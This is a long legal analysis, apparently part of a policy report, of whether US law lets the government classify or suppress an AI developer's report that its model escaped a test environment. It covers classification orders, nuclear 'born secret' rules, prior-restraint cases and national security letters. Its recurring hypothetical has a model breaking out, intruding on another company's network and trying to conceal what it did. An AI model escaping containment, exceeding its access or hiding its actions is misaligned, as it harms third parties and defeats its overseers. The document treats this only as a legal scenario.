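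Even if information meets these tests, an official may not classify it for an improper purpose. The forbidden purposes are the same as in the transport-security law, and include hiding a violation of law and preventing embarrassment. An official who knowingly or negligently breaks the rule can face a reprimand or lose the power to classify. But an official who wants to hide an embarrassing failure can often point to a real security risk in the same document.

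Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This rule would help a developer publish a general finding about how models represent goals. It would help much less with a finding that a model can attack computer networks, because that finding clearly relates to national security.

### Why a developer's own finding normally falls outside

The developer in the test case would rely on the remaining condition, which is that the information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. The developer's engineers discovered the escape while testing the company's model on its own computers and at its expense. The government does not own that finding, and nobody produced it for the government.

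The regulations that implement the executive order on classification do not support the claim that an agency controls a finding because it has ordered the developer to keep quiet about it. *Reporting and Definitions*, in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, defines control as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or its successor, to regulate access to it. An agency that first heard of the incident from the developer did not originate the information.

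President Jimmy Carter's 1978 classification order explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the researcher had drawn on classified material. Obama's order omits this provision. An agency could argue that the omission leaves more room for classification, but the ownership and control condition points to the same result in most cases.

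A president could delete the condition at any time, which would let officials classify more documents but would not by itself bind a private company. The order's penalties, such as suspension, removal and loss of access to classified information, apply to government employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. To punish a company with no such connection to the government, the president would need a statute, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Youngstown*.

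Prosecutors might use the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes people who pass on information relating to the national defence. Its main provisions do not mention classification, so a developer could not defeat a charge just by showing that its finding failed the control test. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, books and correspondence with manufacturers. The judges stressed that the government had not tried to keep this information secret. *Heine* would only partly protect the developer, because an unpublished incident report is not openly available and an agency that demands silence is trying to keep it secret. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer acted wilfully and had reason to believe the information could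 injure the United States or help a foreign country, which would be hard if the developer had disclosed only a carefully edited safety warning.

### When the government gains a claim to the finding

If the developer was testing the model under a government contract, however, an authorised official can classify its report, because a report that an agency paid for is information produced for the government. A contractor or grantee that believes something it has created needs classification must protect the material and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. If the Defense Department had hired the developer to test whether the model could attack military networks, and the model escaped during that work, the developer would have to wait for the decision before publishing.

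Many AI developers sell services to the government, but this does not turn everything they know into government information. An agency might claim that any finding by a contractor is covered, since the eCFR counts contractors and their subcontractors as agency "employees" for classification purposes. That definition, however, only determines who must follow the rules. A company that supplies chatbots to one department does not produce its unrelated safety research for that department. The developer's best protection is a contract that clearly separates the two kinds of work, because a single team may use the same computers and the same model for both.

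Government data can have a similar effect. Anyone who summarises or restates classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, a practice called derivative classification. If an agency gave the developer a classified account of a software flaw and the model then exploited that flaw, a report on the attack would probably repeat classified information. The developer could remove the account of the flaw and publish the rest. Similarly, the order encourages officials to put classified information in a separate annex, whenever practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document.

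Cleared employees are a harder case because they have signed agreements to protect what the government tells them. Those agreements do not make the laboratory's own discoveries secret, but an engineer who has read a classified briefing on a cyberattack technique may later recognise it in the laboratory's test logs. An uncleared colleague could describe the logs freely, but if the engineer does so, an agency may suspect that her account draws on the briefing. The laboratory can reduce this risk by recording what its staff discovered before any of them received the government's information.

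A developer that gives an agency a copy of an incident report should keep its right to publish the original. The agency may classify its own analysis of the report. It may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts that together reveal something the individual facts do not. For example, five developers might each report a minor escape, and an analyst might notice that all five involved software used by the military. The government could classify the combined analysis, but each developer could still describe its own incident.

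### Challenging a classification

The order encourages anyone with authorised access to information to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. The agency must have an impartial official or panel review the challenge, and must protect the challenger from retaliation. A challenger who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of senior officials from six bodies, including the Defense and Justice Departments. The panel's decisions bind the whole government unless the president overrules them.

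This procedure is of little use to the developer in the test case. Only an authorised person can bring a challenge, and that requires a favourable security determination, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information, so a company without cleared staff cannot bring one. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes these challenges as an internal mechanism.

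Members of the public can instead request a declassification review, but the process is slow. An agency has a year to answer the request and another 180 days to decide an appeal before the requester can go to the panel over the delay. The panel may then send the case back and give the agency the same period again. In August 2026 ISOO counted more than 1,200 pending appeals, over half of them brought because an agency had missed a deadline. A developer that wanted to warn other laboratories about a current danger could not wait for this process, and would do better to argue in court that the classification did not bind it.

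### Information that is secret from birth

Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear secrets, is classified automatically, whereas other information is open until an official classifies it. *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to continue the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The replacement Act of 1954 kept the category. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

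The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for data that private people create. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would possess Restricted Data even if no official had seen it. Executive Order 13526 leaves this category to the Act, so the order's ownership and control condition does not apply.

The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person intended that result. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure, as the government did against a publisher in one case.

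### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced together the design from published material, visits to nuclear facilities and interviews with scientists and officials. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear policy. The magazine sent material from the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the material contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused.

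The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March, then issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Government witnesses told him that the article brought together, for the first time in print, concepts essential to a working bomb. The magazine's experts answered that a competent physicist could find these concepts in open sources. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a state, but he found that it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

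The magazine had a strong precedent against prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the Papers were historical, the government had not shown convincingly how they would harm national security, and no statute had authorised the injunction. In the magazine's case, he found that the Atomic Energy Act authorised an injunction and that publication would probably cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than wrongly restricting speech.

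The government's claim soon weakened. In May a researcher working for the magazine's side found reports containing detailed weapons information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake. Warren refused to lift the injunction, and the magazine appealed. On 16 September, three days after the appeals court heard arguments, a Madison newspaper published a long letter about hydrogen bomb design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

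The injunction lasted about six months but settled very little law. Warren was a trial judge, whose rulings do not bind other courts, his decision was only preliminary, and the appeals court never ruled. *Article VIII*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that the case might have let the Supreme Court decide whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. Warren did not settle that question. He relied on evidence about the harm this particular article could do, so his ruling gives little support to a claim that the government may suppress any data within the Act's definition, however harmless.

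An agency that wanted to silence an AI developer would cite United States v. Progressive to show that a court can stop a private publisher from releasing technical information it assembled itself. But Judge Warren relied on a statute written for nuclear information, and nobody disputed the destructive power of the weapon involved. An agency has no equivalent statute for a model that escaped from a test, and the harm would be much harder to prove.

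### When a model answers nuclear questions

The born-secret rule would apply more directly if a model produced nuclear weapons information. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that the Atomic Energy Act may well cover AI models and could override state laws on nuclear risks from them. No court is known to have decided this, but on a plain reading, the Act's definition covers a correct weapon design whether a person or a model writes it.

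A developer that tests whether its model can help design nuclear weapons may end up holding Restricted Data without any means of knowing it. If the model proposes a solution to a problem in bomb design, the developer cannot safely ask an uncleared physicist whether the solution is right, and an official who confirmed it could reveal a nuclear secret by doing so. The developer can reasonably withhold the solution and publish a general warning that the model appears able to help with nuclear weapons. Such a warning describes the model and contains no weapons data, although an agency might object if the warning named the design problem that the model had solved.

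Developers have partly avoided the difficulty by having the government do the testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with the models in May 2025, described a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal. Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations itself. To protect sensitive information, NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, which did not publish the results.

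OpenAI took a different approach with its o1 model in December 2024, testing the model in-house on unclassified questions and publishing the scores. It acknowledged in the system card that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited what it could assess, and that a full evaluation would require work with the Energy Department. The public could inspect the result, but the test left out the steps most relevant to building a weapon.

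Secret tests can still produce usable safety measures, because a government that cannot reveal why an answer is dangerous may still be able to tell a developer which answers to block. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, built with NNSA, that sorts conversations to detect dangerous nuclear questions. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that engineers without security clearances could read, and Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

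### When a developer learns its own classified score

Cyber capabilities have no born-secret rule, but a classified test can also keep findings secret. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to share the results of its classified cyber test with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, a term the order itself does not define, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out.

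A score on this test easily meets the control condition because the government produced it. An official could classify the score, even though it describes a private company's product, if they identified the damage disclosure would cause. The government would then normally give the score only to cleared staff, who could not pass it on. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expected participating companies to learn how their models scored but warned that a model's developers might not if they lacked clearances. The engineers best placed to fix a dangerous behaviour might then know only that someone in the company was worried about it.

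The classified score does not make the underlying capability secret. If the developer's own tests show that its model can break into a bank's network, the company may publish that result before or after the government's test. But the developer could reveal what the government measures if it designed a new test to imitate the classified one, or chose which results to publish because of the score. Uncleared staff should therefore design and run the public tests, and the company should keep dated records of them.

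The government has a fair case for keeping the tasks secret. Adversaries who knew them could work out which attacks the government can detect, and a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. Tech Policy Press compared the review with export controls, under which the government publishes thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, but keeps its assessment methods secret. It argued that classification should cover specific technical findings, and that the public should know that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. That division would fit Executive Order 13526, which requires officials to mark which parts of each document are classified and which are not.

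The order is also relevant to the government's refusal to release its review framework to Protect Democracy. If officials classified the document only after the group requested it in August 2026, an agency head, a deputy or the designated senior official had to direct its classification, document by document. The classification date is not publicly known.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers have proposed a law that would treat AI research more like nuclear research. In the version that *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify different kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. Researchers could publish their findings once the government had declassified them. Anyone who published earlier would face penalties similar to those for releasing other classified information. The purpose would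 be to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states.

Supporters cite the history of the atomic bomb. Before the government imposed any secrecy, physicists led by Leo Szilard agreed to withhold some results. One paper they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The unpublished paper could have corrected their mistake. The episode shows that withholding one result at the right moment can slow a rival, but the scientists did it voluntarily and nobody had to defend it in court.

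*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international body would divide restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. The restrictions would cover methods that greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computing power needed to train them. The proposal cites the born-secret rule as its precedent. A treaty could oblige the United States to pass such a law, but the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has held that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

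The constitutional objection is serious, and Mark and Scher accept it even though they consider research classification sound policy. They expect courts to protect academic AI research as speech, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Barring publication would then be a prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A training method rarely poses such a threat on its own, because someone else would have to read about it, obtain the computing power, build a model and then misuse it or lose control of it. The researcher's lawyers could cite each of these steps to argue that the harm is neither direct nor immediate.

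*Bernstein v. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s, supports the same conclusion. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a government licence to publish his encryption program because export rules treated it as a weapon. A federal trial court ruled that his source code was protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final decision. A researcher could cite the reasoning, but no court would have to follow it.

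Another objection is that officials would classify too much. In fiscal year 2017, the last with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The oversight office stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were too unreliable. A similar system for AI would have to cover a field where thousands of people publish, many of them abroad and beyond the reach of American law. The government cannot keep a design secret once outsiders can work it out for themselves, as it found when Hansen's letter appeared.

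Even a law of this kind might not silence the developer in the test case. Both proposals aim mainly at methods for building more powerful models, and a report that a model left its test environment describes no such method. The developer might have to remove a passage explaining which training technique made the model better at finding software flaws. It could still publish that the model escaped and what it did afterwards, unless Congress also made dangerous model behaviour a classified subject.

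## When does the First Amendment allow an order not to publish?

Even if Congress clearly authorised secrecy about AI incidents, a court would have to decide whether a particular order violated the First Amendment. The government would have to show that publication would cause grave and almost immediate harm, and that no lesser measure would prevent it. An agency could probably defend a short ban on publishing a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, but probably not an order stopping the developer from saying that an incident had happened. Both conclusions are inferences from cases about newspapers, grand jury witnesses and encryption software.

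### The rule against prior restraint

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published a Minneapolis newspaper that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting gangsters. A state law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge used it against Near. To avoid the ban, he would have had to prove that his charges were true and that he had published them with good motives. The Court ruled 5–4 that the law was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that making publishers prove this to a judge was the essence of censorship, and that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel afterwards.

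A prior restraint does more damage than a later penalty because it keeps the public from seeing and judging the words. It is also riskier to defy, because courts can usually punish a speaker for disobeying a judge's order even if a higher court later finds the order unconstitutional.

Hughes accepted some exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, a government could stop anyone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of troops. He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. Near's case involved none of these, so the remarks were not part of the ruling, but later judges have used the troop-ship example as a starting point in national security cases. An enemy can act on a sailing date at once, with little other information. A government lawyer would try to show that the developer's information was just as easy to misuse.

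### The Pentagon Papers standards

Forty years later the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and lost 6–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The majority agreed only on a short unsigned opinion, which held that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it. All nine justices wrote separately, and they set very different standards.

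| Justice | When a court may forbid publication |
|---|---|
| Hugo Black | Never, if the publication is news |
| William Douglas | Never on the president's authority alone; he left open what Congress could do in a declared war |
| William Brennan | Only if the government proves that publication will inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea |
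| Potter Stewart | Only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people |
| Byron White | Only on a very strong showing, at least unless Congress has expressly authorised limited restraints |
| Thurgood Marshall | Not when Congress has refused to give the president that power |
| John Harlan, dissenting with Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun | When the subject falls within the president's foreign-affairs power and the head of the department has personally decided that disclosure would irreparably harm national security |

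None of these standards won a majority, though lawyers often cite Stewart's, and the judge in the *Progressive* case relied on it. Stewart and White believed that releasing some of the documents would harm the country, yet voted for the newspapers. An agency therefore needs more than a sincere and possibly correct belief that disclosure would do damage. Brennan would have applied his standard even to a temporary order that gave judges time to read the documents. He objected that the government had argued only about what publication "could" or "might" do. An agency predicting how attackers would use an incident report would probably have to argue in the same terms.

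The government would have had a better chance with a statute behind it. Marshall pointed out that Congress had rejected a proposal in 1917 to let the president ban the publication of defence information, and had refused in 1957 to make it a crime to disclose classified information. A clear statute might have won over both Marshall and White, who with the three dissenters would have made a majority. That possibility is a good reason for an administration to go to Congress before trying to silence a developer.

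White also warned that the newspapers could still be prosecuted after they published, and he saw no difficulty in upholding convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. Douglas disagreed that the main espionage provision in the case covered publishing, noting that Congress had used the word "publish" in other sections of the same chapter but not in that one. A developer that defeats a secrecy order would still need to check whether any criminal statute covers what it plans to publish.

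### Why a ban on one subject meets strict scrutiny

The developer could also object that the order singles out one subject. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a church's roadside signs, the Supreme Court held that a rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Such a rule normally has to survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The instruction in the test case is plainly content-based, because an official would have to read the developer's blog post to know whether it broke the order. If the developer could still tell customers that its testing was safe but not that a test had gone wrong, the order would also favour one side of a debate, which courts are even more hostile to.

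Protecting national security is a compelling interest, but an agency has to show how publishing the specific words it wants to suppress would threaten it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression, and the Court required evidence that the games caused harm. By the same reasoning, an agency could not rely on the general danger of cyberattacks and would need evidence that the particular disclosure would help attackers.

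The agency would also have to prove that milder measures would fail. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court rejected a law that pushed sexually explicit cable channels into late-night hours, because parents could ask the cable company to block them and the government had not shown that this was ineffective. In the test case, the agency could let the developer publish immediately without the exploit code, or publish everything once the software's maker had released a fix. An order to say nothing would be lawful only if both alternatives were inadequate. OpenAI's long public report on the Hugging Face attack would help the developer, because the agency would have to explain why a similar report had become too dangerous.

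In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to give media companies greater speech rights than other corporations, which weakens any argument by an agency that a technology company deserves less protection than a newspaper. Justice White noted in 1971 that labour and trade regulators routinely order companies to stop making certain statements, but those orders deal with matters such as threats against employees and unfair competition. Courts do give advertising less protection, though a report that a product broke into someone else's computers is unlikely to count as advertising.

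### Information the developer already had

The developer's argument is strongest for facts it discovered without the government's help. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), a Florida reporter named Smith had gathered information about alleged misconduct in the local prosecutor's and sheriff's offices. A special prosecutor then called him before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates crimes in secret. Under Florida law, he could face prosecution if he ever revealed his testimony.

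The justices ruled unanimously that Florida could not stop Smith from publishing his own testimony after the grand jury's term had ended. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Court had allowed a judge to restrict a newspaper's use of documents it obtained only because a court made its opponent in a lawsuit hand them over. The justices distinguished that case because Smith had known his facts before he testified. They also saw an obvious danger that officials would use the law to silence people who knew about official misconduct. Even Florida's lawyer said at oral argument that witnesses were free to disclose what they knew before they entered the grand jury room.

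The developer in the test case likewise knew about the escape before any agency did. If an agency demanded a report and then claimed that its contents were now confidential government information, it would be doing much the same thing Florida tried to do. *Butterworth* therefore gives the developer a constitutional argument against reading section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act to cover a company's own findings. Applying the case this way is an inference, but the facts are similar.

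In its ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open whether a state could silence a witness while a second grand jury continued the same investigation. An agency still investigating the break-in would rely on that open question. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, doubted that a state could suppress what a witness already knew, even while the grand jury was sitting. He was less sure whether a state could suppress the fact that the witness had told the grand jury about it, because the state had in a sense created that information.

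The developer has some protection even if a court decides that the order is not a prior restraint. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), two West Virginia newspapers had named a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate. Their reporters got the name by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor at the school. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to publish such a name without a court's approval. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless punishment serves "a state interest of the highest order".

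West Virginia's interest in rehabilitating young offenders did not meet that standard. Even if it had, the law served that interest poorly. It applied only to newspapers, and three radio stations had already broadcast the name. All 50 states tried to keep such names confidential, but only five punished outsiders for publishing them, which suggested that punishment was unnecessary. The U.S. Supreme Court called its holding narrow, and ten years later, in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, it again declined to rule that the government may never punish a truthful publication.

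The developer could have trouble showing that it "lawfully obtained" the information, because its model entered the victim's system without permission. The closest precedent is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials during pay negotiations, and a radio host who received the tape broadcast it. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the host because he had played no part in the interception and the call concerned a public matter. The developer cannot claim that it played no part, since its own model carried out the break-in. But it lawfully created the logs on its own computers, and those should be enough to show what the model did. It has a much weaker claim to publish files that the model copied from the victim.

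A developer that had promised secrecy would also be in a weaker position, as a former CIA officer was in *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

### How much a court would defer to the government

Judges know much less about cyberattacks than the agencies that defend against them, and the Supreme Court has often deferred to the government on security questions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations even when the support consisted of speech. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group on the government's terrorist list, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court accepted that the ban restricted speech based on its content and applied a demanding test, but still ruled 6–3 for the government. The government had argued that even peaceful training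 could free a group's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judgements about such risks often have to rest on informed predictions because hard evidence is unavailable.

The Court gave similar weight to the government's predictions in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), though it applied a less demanding test because it found the law did not target any particular message. An agency would argue that it, too, has information a judge lacks, such as which hostile groups are looking for a flaw and how quickly they could use it. The agency's position would be stronger if Congress had made the same finding in a statute.

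*Holder* would help the agency prove that a disclosure is dangerous, but it would do less to justify complete silence. The ban covered only support given to listed foreign groups or coordinated with them. Roberts stressed that the plaintiffs could still say whatever they liked independently. A developer that warns the public about its own model is speaking independently. Roberts also did not suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations, and the Court said it would not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

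A judge may also question a security claim if there is evidence of another motive. The news outlet SAN reported that Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the department had retaliated against the company for refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The developer in the test case would benefit from this decision only if it had similar evidence, such as an email showing that officials wanted to avoid bad publicity.

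### Is exploit code speech?

An agency could avoid strict scrutiny for part of the report by convincing a court that it was regulating conduct. Exploit code gives a computer instructions, and anyone who runs it against an unpatched system may get in without understanding how the code works. The agency would argue that publishing such code is closer to handing out a tool than to expressing an idea.

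Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known challenge to the encryption export rules. In 1999 an appeals panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion, so the reasoning is not binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is more useful because it still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering four states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said, in a passage that Mark and Scher quote, that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Because the government had changed its rules, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions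 were constitutional.

Mark and Scher also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which may be the agency's best precedent. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it. The court applied a less demanding test because, in its view, Congress had targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed. An agency could make the same argument about code that breaks into other people's computers if Congress had passed a comparable statute.

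This argument does not easily extend to an ordinary description of the flaw. A skilled attacker could turn a precise description into working code, so an agency would want to suppress both. But a computer cannot execute an explanation in English, and the agency would be restricting it because of what readers could learn, which would bring back strict scrutiny. The government's treatment of Junger illustrates the problem, because it let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence but required one for the electronic version.

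EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argued in 2026 that export controls on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited regulation. The courts have had little chance to rule on this, because the lawsuit over the June directive to Anthropic made no First Amendment argument, according to SAN. Some lawyers doubt that the First Amendment covers a model's weights, which people do not read the way they read source code. That doubt matters less in the test case, where the developer wants to publish a report, not the model.

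### The five layers of the test case

If Congress has not passed a statute authorising the order, the developer should win on that ground alone. If it has, the existing cases point to different results for different parts of the developer's report. These results are inferences, and a judge could reasonably disagree with some of them.

The agency could probably defend a ban on publishing code that exploits the technical flaw, and perhaps the details needed to write it, until users have time to install a patch. The model's break-in has already shown that the exploit works, so the agency would not have to guess whether the code could cause harm. Attackers could use it immediately against anyone running the software, much as an enemy could use a troopship's sailing date. The ban would also cover only a small, easily identified part of the report. Even so, it might not satisfy Brennan's standard,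 because nobody can prove that an attacker will inevitably strike before users install the patch.

The agency would weaken its case if it also forbade the developer to tell the software's maker about the flaw, because the flaw would then stay unfixed for longer and the order would increase the danger to everyone who used the software. An intelligence agency might want the flaw left unfixed so that it could use it against foreign targets. A court would then have to decide how far to defer to the agency's judgement when it left American users exposed. The courts did not resolve that question in any of the cases above.

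A ban on saying that a model left its test environment and entered another company's system would be much harder to defend. The statement gives an attacker no instructions. The agency would have to argue that the news would prompt someone to search for the weakness, find it and exploit it before the maker repaired it. Each step is uncertain and depends on someone else's decision, so the harm would be neither direct nor immediate in Stewart's sense. An obvious milder measure is to let the developer announce the incident but withhold the flaw. The developer also learned of the incident on its own, and a court would very likely treat the incident as a matter of public concern.

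The agency might still win a delay of a few days in unusual circumstances. For example, copies of the model might be running on outside computers, and an announcement might lead whoever controls those computers to hide the copies. Investigators might also suspect that an employee helped the model escape. *Butterworth* did not settle what happens during a continuing investigation, so a judge could accept a short delay in either case, but the reason for it would disappear once the danger had passed.

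Whether a court would allow an order covering the model's conduct depends on how much detail the developer wants to publish. The developer should be able to say that the model looked for a way out and then tried to conceal what it had done. Exact prompts that would make the model repeat the attack are closer to exploit code, but the harm is less direct because an attacker would also need a model capable of carrying it out. The prompts may be useless to outsiders if the model is unreleased. The agency has a better argument if anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold. A court would probably expect the agency to identify the dangerous passages instead of banning the whole account.

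**Those affected.** An agency could not suppress a victim company's name merely to spare it embarrassment, because the Court held in *Butterworth* that protecting reputations does not normally justify a ban on truthful speech. The agency might succeed if naming the company would expose it to attack. In a closely comparable New Jersey Supreme Court case, *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, a journalist wanted to report that New Brunswick's police director lived hours away in Cape May, and to publish his address. Daniel's Law, a state statute, protects the home addresses of certain officials and their families. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, the court agreed in June 2025 that the address related to a matter of public concern but upheld the law.

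Kratovil could therefore name the town but not the exact address. A court could similarly let the developer say that its model entered a hospital's network while requiring it to withhold the hospital's name until the hospital has repaired its systems. The comparison is imperfect because everyone in Kratovil's case agreed that the state's interest was of the highest order, which the developer would probably dispute in its own case. The decision also came from a state court interpreting the state constitution, though it applied First Amendment principles. Customers' personal records are a simpler matter, since the public has little need to see them and privacy laws may already protect them.

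The developer has a weaker case for disclosing the order itself, because it knows about the order only from the government. Scalia's reasoning in *Butterworth* would help the agency here, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Smith could describe his experience before the grand jury. But an order is an official act, and criticism of officials is the speech that Hughes was most concerned to protect in *Near*. A judge might accept secrecy about the order for as long as revealing it would warn a suspect. If the developer has already announced the incident, though, adding that an agency told it to withhold the exploit code would give attackers almost nothing.

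## How closely do courts review a secrecy order?

American courts give a lot of weight to an official's claim that a disclosure would be dangerous, but they no longer treat it as final proof. They often test the claim against evidence that the silenced company never sees. Congress has not written a review procedure for secrecy orders about AI incidents. The most developed model for one is the law on national security letters, which companies have been challenging in court since 2004.

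How closely the court reviews the order could decide the test case. The developer and the agency would agree on most of the facts but disagree about what attackers would do if the developer published them. A judge who had to accept the agency's prediction would uphold almost any order, however strict the constitutional test.

### How a national security letter imposes silence

18 USC 2709, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, lets the FBI send these letters to telephone and internet companies. The FBI can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records if they are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. It cannot use a letter to get the contents of messages.

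A letter does not automatically silence the company that receives it. A senior official must first issue a certification, a formal statement that disclosure may cause a harm listed in the statute. The official must be the FBI director, a deputy assistant director or above at headquarters, or the head of a field office. The listed harms are:

- a danger to national security
- interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation
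- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to someone's life or physical safety.

The company and its staff may not then tell anyone that the FBI has asked for the records. They can tell a lawyer, to get legal advice, and anyone whose help they need to comply, but those people must also keep the request secret. The FBI can ask for the names of everyone the company has told, except its lawyers.

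The rules for challenging the ban are in 18 USC 3511. The company can file its own petition or notify the government that it wants a court to review the ban. Within 30 days of that notice, the government must apply to a federal court for an order that keeps the ban in place. Its application must include another certification, this time with a "statement of specific facts" showing that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. The judge must grant the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of these harms.

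The judge "should rule expeditiously" but has no deadline, and the ban stays in force until the ruling. Section 2709 contains no penalty for breaking the ban. To enforce it, the government has to get a court order and then ask the court to punish disobedience of that order as contempt. However, a separate obstruction law allows up to five years in prison for a recipient who discloses a letter to obstruct an investigation.

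If Congress copied this procedure for AI incidents, the developer in the test case could object by sending a short notice, and the agency would then have a month to go to court. The software's maker might well fix the flaw before the judge ruled.

### From conclusive certification to strict scrutiny

In 2004 the FBI sent a letter to a small internet company in New York. Its owner, Nicholas Merrill, could not reveal that he had received it, so he sued as "John Doe". A trial judge ruled in his favour. In 2006, before the appeal was over, Congress amended the law to let recipients challenge the ban in court. But if one of several top officials certified that disclosure might endanger national security or harm diplomatic relations, the judge had to treat the certification as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith.

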